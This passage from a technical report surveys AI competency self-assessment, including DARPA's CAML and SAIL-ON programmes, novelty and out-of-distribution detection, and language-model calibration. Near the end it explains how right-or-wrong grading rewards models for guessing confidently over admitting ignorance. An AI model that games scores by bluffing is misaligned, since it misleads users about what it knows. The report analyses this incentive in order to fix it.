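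The lower fidelity figure comes from a summary that used only a few combinations of conditions, and the higher one comes from the topic model's full description of each image. This looser test let the system use more information, so the gain may be real. But DARPA wanted statements that people could understand, and an operator can understand "night, with rain" much more easily than a mixture of learned topics, so the 80% is probably closer to what an operator would get.

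Planer and Sierchio calculated fidelity with the Brier score, for which lower is better, but they do not explain how they converted it to a percentage. If they subtracted the score from 1, a fidelity of 80% corresponds to a Brier score of 0.20. A system that always gave a probability of one half would then get 75%, so 80% would be only slightly better than uninformative predictions.

Reliability was meant to turn the estimates into action. An operator might require the network to detect 99% of obstacles in sunshine in time to avoid them. MindfuL would recognise the sunshine, estimate the chance that the network would mistake a close obstacle for a distant one, and suggest an alternative if that chance was too high. As the paper is worded, MindfuL would do this only when failure was more than 99% likely, which would be far too late. The intended trigger was presumably an estimated success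 rate below 99%.

All these scores are BAE's own and come from simulations in the programme's second year. Coverage is easy to calculate in simulation because the engineers chose the weather and have a complete list of the conditions, which nobody has for a real battlefield. Planer and Sierchio also measured the network's competency on its training images. Networks usually do better on images they have trained on than on new ones, so MindfuL may have learned to overestimate the network's abilities. Keeping some images out of training for this purpose, as engineers do when they fit a temperature, would have avoided the problem.

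### Machine self-confidence

A memory of past performance is less useful for a robot that has to plan a new route. Such a robot can instead simulate the task and see how often it succeeds. Israelsen and colleagues built Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework based on this idea. It calculates the robot's self-confidence from five factors, whereas an earlier approach required people to set it by hand for each situation.

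| Factor | Question | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | Yes |
| Solver quality | Is the method of finding a plan good enough for this task? | Yes |
| Model quality | Does the agent's model match the real world? | In a later version |
| Alignment with user intent | Did the agent understand what the user wanted? | No |
| Past experience | How did it do on similar tasks? | No |

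To assess outcomes, the agent simulates the task many times using its own plan and its own model of the world. The user sets a minimum acceptable result. The agent then works out two averages over all the runs. G is the average amount by which the results exceed the minimum, counting runs below it as zero, and L is the average amount by which they fall short, counting runs above it as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

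score = (G − L) ÷ (G + L)

The score runs from −1, when every run falls below the minimum, to 1, when every run exceeds it. Suppose the minimum is 0 and the result is equally likely to be 25 or −5. Then G is 12.5, L is 2.5, and the score is 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67.

In the paper's main example, a truck loaded with doughnuts has to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang catches it. The truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step. To finish with at least 0 points, it has to arrive within ten steps. On one road network, the gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of 10,000 simulated runs, so the score was negative. The truck was following the best possible plan, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the task. On a network with more escape routes, the same kind of truck got a much higher score.

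The score is not a probability of success. A plan with a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 20 scores 0.66, almost the same as the earlier example with 25 and −5. The earlier plan fails half the time, while this one fails once in 100 times but loses four times as much. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest alternatives, including one that ignores the size of gains and losses. It gives the earlier plan a score of 0 and this one 0.98. An operator would ideally see both kinds of score, because neither alone shows both how often a plan fails and how bad the failures are.

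Finding the best plan often takes too much computation, so the agent uses an approximate method. To assess solver quality, the framework compares the spread of results from the approximate plan with the spread from a trusted reference method. When the reference method is too slow to run, a learned model predicts how it would have performed.

### When the agent's model is wrong

If a bridge has collapsed but the agent's model still contains it, every simulated truck crosses safely. The score may then be close to 1, and running ten thousand simulations instead of a hundred does not correct the error. Israelsen and colleagues accept that designers cannot guarantee that all their assumptions hold in every setting, and that an agent's assessment may not match its actual competence. They address this with a separate factor for model quality, which compares the model's predictions with what the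 agent observes.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, used this comparison to decide when an agent should reassess itself. They calculated a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. When the index dropped below 0.05, the agent ran its simulations again. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is actually at 10.5 metres, the index is 0.62, so the result is unsurprising. At 12 metres the index is about 0.046, which is low enough to trigger new simulations.

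DARPA funded the work. In the test, a simulated agent chose whichever of three delivery points had the highest score, and it made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, assessing once at the start worked as well as reassessing along the way, and both worked better than choosing at random. In another set of trials, the obstacles moved after ten time steps, leaving the agent's map out of date. In those trials, agents that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than those that assessed only once.

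This remedy works best when the agent can see what is wrong. Here it could observe the new obstacles and add them to its map, and the rest of its model was an exact copy of the simulated world. A robot would not detect soft sand that looks like firm ground until it had started to sink. Even then, a new simulation would not help much unless the model included sand.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a follow-up from January 2024, tested the method on a real wheeled robot. The model-quality score was significantly lower when the robot met sandbags or a cardboard box that its model did not contain. In simulation, checking the model took 0.003 seconds, but a full reassessment with ten simulated drives took 46 seconds. The robot had 60 seconds of driving time to complete its whole task, and the experiment did not count reassessment time toward that limit, although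 a robot under fire would have no such pause.

Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, have the robot track whether the assumptions behind its design still hold. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot may rest on a huge number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computation than making the decisions. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second assessment that estimates whether the first is correct, though this estimate could also be wrong.

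### Do operators make better choices?

DARPA decided that the programme would judge the accuracy of the machines' reports, not how people perceived them, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*. But an accurate report is useless if operators ignore it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested operators' reactions to such reports in an online experiment with 155 people.

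Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with craters, and the task ended if the robot drove into one. Participants could drive by hand, let the robot drive itself, or abort. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move by hand. Some participants had a robot that drove well, while others had one that often moved at random. Every participant did some tasks with a report of the robot's confidence and some without. The report used a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", and was based on 100 simulated runs for some participants and random for others.

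Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. Conlon and colleagues called the effect moderate, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their published test result implies about 0.15, which is usually considered small. People also aborted more often when they saw a report, so successes did not rise by as much as failures fell. Aborting was often sensible, since it was the best choice whenever the robot's chance of failure was above 60% and driving by hand was no better.

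The reports did not significantly increase trust. The p-values were 0.06 for the robot's perceived capability and 0.25 for its perceived reliability, both above the 0.05 threshold for significance. The quality of the robot's driving had a large effect on both ratings. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people were rating the driving and not the reports. An increase in average trust may also be the wrong measure, because an accurate report of "very bad" confidence should reduce trust.

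A better test is whether people relied on the robot when they should have. They took control more often after a "bad" or "very bad" report, but they also tended to follow the random reports. Participants in Cresswell's trial of conformal sets were similarly willing to follow what they saw on the screen. An inaccurate self-assessment could therefore do harm by leading an operator to hand control to a robot that is about to fail.

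The evidence is weaker than the number of tasks suggests. Each person did several of the more than 1,200 tasks, but the statistical tests seem to treat the tasks as independent observations, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The participants were also members of the public playing a simple game. The 2024 follow-up included a demonstration with a real robot and a human supervisor, but the supervisor was the paper's first author.

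### After the programme

DARPA now lists the programme as complete. Its page, DARPA's *CAML*, describes the aims but names no military system that uses the results. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a March entry from the Pentagon's test office, names Lael Rudd as project lead but gives no results. No evaluation from the planned demonstrations on Defense Department platforms appears to be public, so it is unclear whether MindfuL's scores would hold up outside a simulator.

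Planer and Sierchio said in 2022 that BAE was extending its approach to swarms of drones. The August 2025 revision of Israelsen and colleagues' paper still gives detailed methods for only two of the five factors. It also leaves open how a robot's self-assessment should relate to the formal methods engineers use to certify that a system is safe.

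## SAIL-ON: detecting what the training data did not contain

A robot planning a route will misjudge it if a bridge has collapsed but the robot's model still contains the bridge. In 2019 DARPA announced Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme on failures of this kind. DARPA wanted agents, programs that choose their own actions, to notice that the world had changed and adapt without being told. In GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech*, programme manager Ted Senator gave the example of a chess game whose rules change halfway through. The board might grow, or rooks might start moving like bishops. An agent would have to recognise the change, work out what it was, adjust its play and update its model of the game.

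### What counted as novelty

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as a situation that violates assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. A chess position nobody has played before is not novel in this sense, because the usual rules still apply.

A working group in the programme sorted novelties into eight levels. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of each in a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs.

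| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | A fan starts blowing objects sideways |
| Actions | An existing updraught gets stronger |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side |
| Environments | Gravity reverses |
| Goals | The updraught starts pushing objects down |
| Events | A storm begins after the first bird dies |

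The programme's researchers also rated novelties as easy, medium or hard. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the rating describes how hard a novelty is to cope with, which can differ from how hard it is to notice. For example, a new colour is obvious but usually harmless, while a stronger updraught can't be seen until something flies through it.

In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues complained that definitions of novelty were inconsistent and proposed a formal framework. Gamage and colleagues describe the framework as treating the world, the agent's observations and the agent's internal state separately. A new launcher completely hidden by netting changes the world but not the agent's observations, so the agent cannot detect it.

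### Keeping the novelties secret

DARPA complained that researchers usually tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves, so it split the work. Some teams built the test domains and software to generate novelties, others built the agents, and a government team was to check the results and run a final test on a military application. Each agent had to work in several domains, which made tricks that worked in only one game less useful.

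The agent builders saw a few sample novelties, and the evaluators then tested the agents on others. *OpenMIND*, a slide deck by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues at one of the contractors, calls this single-blind evaluation and describes it as an innovation of the programme. Keeping the test novelties secret prevents a team from writing a special rule for each one, but it doesn't make them representative, because an enemy may think of things the game designers did not.

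A test consists of many trials, and each trial is a series of games. It starts with normal games, and at some point the evaluators change something and leave it changed. The main measures are:

- **Correct detection:** the share of trials in which the agent announces a novelty after the change and never before it.
- **Detection delay:** the number of changed games the agent plays before announcing the novelty, including the one in which it does so. The average covers only correctly detected trials.
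- **Recovery:** the share of changed games the agent wins, either over all of them or over the last ones, when it has had time to adapt.

A single false alarm spoils a trial, so an agent that raises one in 1% of normal games has an 18% chance of spoiling a trial that begins with 20 normal games.

Agents begin each trial with no memory of earlier ones, so the tests cannot show whether they get better at handling novelty with practice. Kejriwal and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should improve this way.

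### Angry Birds with altered physics

Gamage and colleagues combined the eight novelties with five kinds of task, such as rolling an object into a pig. They designed the levels so that players had to deal with the novelty to win. Every program played 40 trials for each of the 40 combinations, and each trial had 1 to 40 normal levels followed by 40 changed ones. For comparison, 47 people played shorter trials with four changed levels.

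People correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, nearly always in the first changed level. The best program tested for detection, a former competition entrant called Datalab, did so in about 45% of trials, with an average delay of about eight levels. It detected novelty by tracking changes in the share of levels it won. Gamage and colleagues had considered detection trivial in this design, because the old solution stops working when the novelty appears.

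Even 45% is not much better than random alarms can achieve. Suppose a program ignores the game and raises an alarm at random in 3% of levels. If the number of normal levels is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40, this program gets about 40% of trials right, because its first alarm often comes after the change. But Datalab was much faster, since the random program's average delay is about 17 levels.

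To measure recovery, Gamage and colleagues told the learning programs when the change occurred. The table compares people, a deep Q-network (DQN) that learned by trial and error before the change, and a version of the DQN with an added component for adapting.

| Change | People | DQN, no further learning | DQN with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colour | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| Fan | 85% | 6% | 73% |
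| Magnetic blocks | 69% | 10% | 75% |
| Slingshot on the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed gravity | 92% | 0% | 1% |

The figures give the share of levels won in the second half of the trial, the last two of four for people and the last 20 of 40 for programs. The adapting program did better than people on levels with magnetic blocks, but only after much more practice. It failed almost completely when the slingshot moved or gravity reversed. Detecting the change did not help, because the program still relied on an aiming tool built for normal conditions.

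### Monopoly and the contractors' results

The programs in *NovPhy* were baselines, not agents that DARPA's contractors had built for the programme. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reported results for a contractor's agent that played Monopoly. When the paper was published, the evaluators had not yet told the researchers which novelties the agent had faced.

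The agent kept a list of expected values, such as rents and the probability of each dice roll. When the game departed from one, the agent updated the value and used the new one to choose its moves. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system that also checks the rules. If a player makes an unknown move, or if a move fails although the rules allow it, the system concludes that something has changed, and the kind of mismatch suggests what.

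Each trial in the 2021 evaluation had 100 games against three standard opponents. The table gives some of the results, with the best competing team's win rate for comparison.

| Novelty | Correctly detected | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New kinds of object or action, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| New kinds of object or action, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
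| Changed values such as rents, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Changed values such as rents, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed layout, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Higher detection rates did not bring better performance. The agent detected only 32% of the hard layout changes but won more games with them than it did without any novelty. It detected more of the hard new objects and actions, yet its win rate on those fell sharply. A change can make a game easier, and a program that reads the current board before each move may adapt to a new layout without identifying it as new. Musliner and colleagues similarly concluded that some random behaviour would have got their agent past certain obstacles without any detection.

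In war, noticing a change and stopping may be better than carrying on. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a simulated mission in which an agent scores 1 point for success, 0.5 for detecting the novelty and aborting, and 0 for failure. An agent that maximised this score would continue whenever its chance of success was above 50%. Most commanders would presumably want better odds, since failure can include friendly casualties. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete but gives no results from a military demonstration.

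### When novelty is rare

Musliner and colleagues found that false alarms improved their detection score because so many trials contained a novelty. When they removed a partly random detector from their Angry Birds agent, false alarms fell, but so did correct detections. In actual use, most inputs are familiar, so false alarms become the main problem.

Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel images but also raises an alarm for 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 images, 100 are novel and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms among the 99,900 familiar images. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are right, so an analyst who checked every alarm would probably soon stop checking.

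For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% without any loss of detection. Combining images can also make most alarms right if the novelty persists across them. Suppose the images come in groups of three, 1 group in 1,000 is novel, and the system raises an alarm only if the detector flags all three images. If the errors are independent, the system catches 86% of novel groups and flags about 1 familiar group in 8,000, so 87% of its alarms are right. But consecutive frames often share the same error, and combining images doesn't help when a launcher appears in only one.

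### Scores for detecting an unfamiliar image

A typical detector calculates a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, which gives the 5% false-alarm rate above. The main methods differ in how they calculate the score.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the standard baseline, the classifier's highest probability, and found that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The method needs no extra training, but *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, 2019) notes that "uncertain is not unknown", and the method misses any unfamiliar image that the classifier labels with high confidence. Simpson's recogniser may have given it many such images.

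Energy scores, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, use information that softmax discards when it turns raw scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy method instead calculates

familiarity = ln(sum of exp(raw score) over all labels)

The energy is the negative of this number. Suppose a familiar tank gets raw scores of 6, 3 and 1 for "tank", "truck" and "bus", while an unfamiliar launcher gets 3, 0 and −2. Both get a tank probability of about 0.95, but the tank's familiarity is 6.1 and the launcher's is 3.1. A threshold between the two would flag the launcher. This works only if unfamiliar images get lower raw scores, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

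Other detectors measure distance in the network's feature space, as distance-aware networks do. Some use the distance to the nearest training images instead of fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each class, so they don't have to assume that each class has a simple shape. They also miss a launcher whose features match those of a truck.

A generative model seems to offer a more direct solution. It learns how probable different images are, usually without labels, and the detector flags those with a low likelihood.

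### Why foreign images can have a higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can fail badly. Generative models they had trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would have let the house numbers through and been more likely to flag the training images.

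Their explanation was that pixel values in the house-number images vary less around a similar average. Suppose a simple model treats an image's 3,072 pixel values as independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The log-likelihood of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. That sum is about 3,072 for a familiar image. For a foreign image whose pixel values have the same mean but a variance of 0.25, it is about 768, so the log-likelihood is higher by about 1,152. A completely grey image, with every value at 0, has the highest likelihood, although the model would almost never generate one.

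This suggests flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For familiar images in the example, the sum of squares has a standard deviation of about 78, so the foreign image's sum is 29 standard deviations from the mean. This test fails if a foreign image has a likelihood typical of familiar images.

Other researchers have attributed these high likelihoods to the simplicity of the foreign images, or to models learning how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what objects look like. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in almost any photograph, so a model that has mainly learned this will also assign a high likelihood to images of house numbers. One remedy is to compare the likelihood with that of a second, more general model, which cancels some of the effect of features that all images share.

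Likelihood under even a perfect generative model would not establish whether an input is novel, because it depends on how one measures the input. If a quantity x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout that range. If an engineer records x² instead, the density is 5 where x is 0.1 and about 0.56 where x is 0.9, so the first case looks nine times as typical as the second, although the cases themselves are the same.

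### Why no detector works for every novelty

Some failures occur regardless of which score is used. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, developed a theory that Fang and colleagues introduced in 2022. In this theory, detection is learnable if some method, given enough familiar training data, gets close to the best achievable error in every situation under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable in several settings, including some where familiar and novel inputs can overlap.

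Suppose half of the vehicles a detector is shown are novel launchers, and a tenth of the familiar ones are lorries under netting. An enemy could park the launchers in the open, where they are easy to recognise as new, or hide them under netting, where they look exactly like the netted lorries.

| Treatment of netted vehicles | Error, launchers in the open | Error, launchers under netting |
|---|---|---|
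| Accept as familiar | 0% | 50% |
| Flag as novel | 5% | 5% |

The best achievable error is 0% against the first enemy and 5% against the second, but no single rule achieves both. The training data are the same in both cases because they contain only familiar vehicles, so collecting more data does not show which rule to use.

Detection can fail even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. If the training data forms a ring, a detector that can only draw one circle around it will also accept novel inputs in the middle. Without overlap, detection becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector can draw any boundary, because with enough data it will have seen every familiar input and can flag the rest. But there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, so real detectors must make assumptions about which images resemble each other.

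Fang and colleagues note that some conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turned several of these negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability. Roughly, the usual definition requires that one amount of training data be enough for every situation, while theirs lets the amount depend on the situation. An engineer who doesn't know which situation applies may therefore not know how much training data the detector needs.

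### Large pretrained models

Some newer detectors use a large model pretrained to match images with text. The engineer lists the known labels, such as "tank" and "truck", and adds many unrelated words. The detector flags an image if its best match is one of the unrelated words. This needs no retraining, but the detector may miss an unfamiliar launcher that matches "truck" better than any other word on the list. The meaning of "novel" has also shifted in practice to "outside the engineer's list", because nobody can easily say what is missing from training data that covers much of the internet.

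These models still do worse on unusual images. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 87% of questions correctly on ordinary images, 75% on one set of out-of-distribution images and 59% on a harder set, where guessing would give about 50%. Prompting Google's Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the harder set from 57% to 69% but lowered it on the easier set from 77% to 69%. These figures measure correct answers, not whether a model can detect that an image is unusual.

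Agents built on language models have faced a test much closer to SAIL-ON. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave them tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. An automated pipeline identified an assumption that successful attempts relied on, such as permission to write to a folder, and changed the computer so that the assumption no longer held. The instructions stayed the same, and the pipeline checked that the task was still solvable. The table gives success rates on one of the three sets of tasks.

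| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but did much worse than it on the changed ones. Anyone who chose between them based on tests under familiar conditions would therefore have chosen the worse model for unfamiliar conditions. The comparison may overstate GPT-5.5's performance, because the pipeline kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once.

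Models often found it harder to adapt to the change than to notice it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of attempts, according to an automated judge based on GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so some still failed even when told what had changed.

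Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks of this kind. Ordinary training raised its success rate from 36% to 57% on the original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on the changed ones. When half of the training tasks contained changes, the success rate on new changed tasks rose to 28–30%, with no real loss on the original ones. The same pipeline generated the changes for training and testing, so the gain may be smaller for kinds of changes it would not produce.

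## Language models asked how sure they are

Users can ask a language model how sure it is, which they cannot do with an image classifier. But the reply is only more generated text, like the answer itself. An image classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of labels, while a language model can express the same answer in many ways.

### One meaning, many wordings

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose someone asks who the first US president was, and the model assigns these probabilities:

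| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Washington | 0.5 |
| George Washington | 0.3 |
| It was George Washington | 0.1 |
| John Adams | 0.1 |

A model can give a total probability of 0.9 to answers that name the right man, while the most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5. Length also lowers the probability of a wording. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of about 0.36, even if the only doubt at each step was between synonyms.

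In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, because the model was poor at recognising that all the other answers were wrong and picked that option too rarely.

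### Asking the model whether its answer is true

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues first had the model write an answer. They then showed it the question and answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability it assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True). The confidence depends on the same two tokens however the model words its answer.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall. Models judged their own answers less well than those of smaller models. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking about one of them improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with computer code and multi-step mathematics.

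Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the training target. The table shows how well the predictions worked on other tasks. The ranking score is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher prediction than one it usually can't, so random predictions would score 0.5.

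| Test | Ranking, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | Ranking, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were badly off. On the last-word test, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5, because it predicted failure on almost every question. Training on all four tasks fixed this. On school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, the broader training made the model overconfident instead of underconfident. As with temperature scaling on shifted images, a correction that works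 on familiar questions may not work on new ones.

A model's predictions of its own success may also reflect how hard a question is for any model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

### Confidence in words

Most users see only a model's text, so they depend on what it writes about its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to write its confidence as a percentage, saw no major gain in early experiments, and went back to reading a probability from inside the network.

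A written statement of confidence can also change with the phrasing of the question. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", it replied that it did not. On another question, it replied that it didn't know when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After further training, the model was consistent on both questions. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the fault is, and a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

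Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not help either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked it for Kalai's birthday three times. It returned three different dates, all wrong. None of the replies expressed doubt, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was uncertain.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured a language model's uncertainty from the disagreement among its answers. Their software samples several answers to the same question. A second program compares the answers in pairs and groups those that imply each other. The software then calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread among them.

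Suppose ten answers all have different wording, so their entropy as strings of text is always 3.32 bits:

| Sizes of the groups with the same meaning | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3.32 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3.32 bits | 1.57 bits |

A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities, in both short answers and longer texts. Declining to answer when the entropy was high raised accuracy on the remaining questions. The method needs no retraining and works with different models. An engineer with enough labelled questions could set the entropy cut-off by conformal prediction.

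Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their name for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, so the method misses the error. The method can also flag correct answers, because ten different answers to "Name a city in France" could all be right but would have the highest possible entropy.

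The method also takes a lot of computation. Ten answers take ten times as long to generate as one, and the second program has to check each of their 45 pairs in both directions. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a simpler check, which counts how often the words of an answer occur in the other samples and groups words with similar meanings. It needs less computation but can miss contradictions, because sentences such as "the launcher is empty" and "the launcher is not empty" share almost all their words.

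### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

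Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. The training penalty is −ln(p), as for image classifiers, where p is the probability the model gives the actual text. If the model systematically gave too much probability to the outputs it rates as likely, scaling all those probabilities down would lower the penalty, and training would usually make that change. Reinforcement learning lacks this pressure and moves probability towards whatever earns the most reward.

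Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same loss of calibration in 2022, and found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. If a model gives one option 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, that temperature lowers the 0.97 to about 0.67. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so GPT-4's result should not be read as a measurement of current models.

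More recent reports mostly count errors and include little about confidence. In October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures than the one released three weeks earlier, though fewer than the August model.

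### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors are a natural result of pretraining and that the way developers grade models keeps them in place.

The first part of the argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has little or no evidence of many people's birthdays. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are almost always wrong. Calibration therefore doesn't prevent false statements unless the model also declines to answer when no date is likely.

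Most tests discourage language models from admitting that they don't know an answer. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine graded this way, with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

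Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 12 more right and 28 wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always answers | 72 | 28 | 72 | 44 | −12 |

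An ordinary leaderboard would put the guessing model 12 points ahead. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty to existing tests and stating the required confidence, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering earns more than zero points on average only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the model should answer only above 75% confidence, a wrong answer must lose 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. At a confidence of 0.8, answering then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 0.6, it loses an average of 0.6 points. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

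The same rule applies as for accepting a target recogniser's output. A wrong answer scores 4 points less than a right one and abstaining scores 1 point less, so the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 1 − 1 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

A tester can also ask the same questions with confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% and check whether the model abstains more often as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The tester only needs to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and doesn't have to extract a probability from free text.

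### Objections to the grading argument

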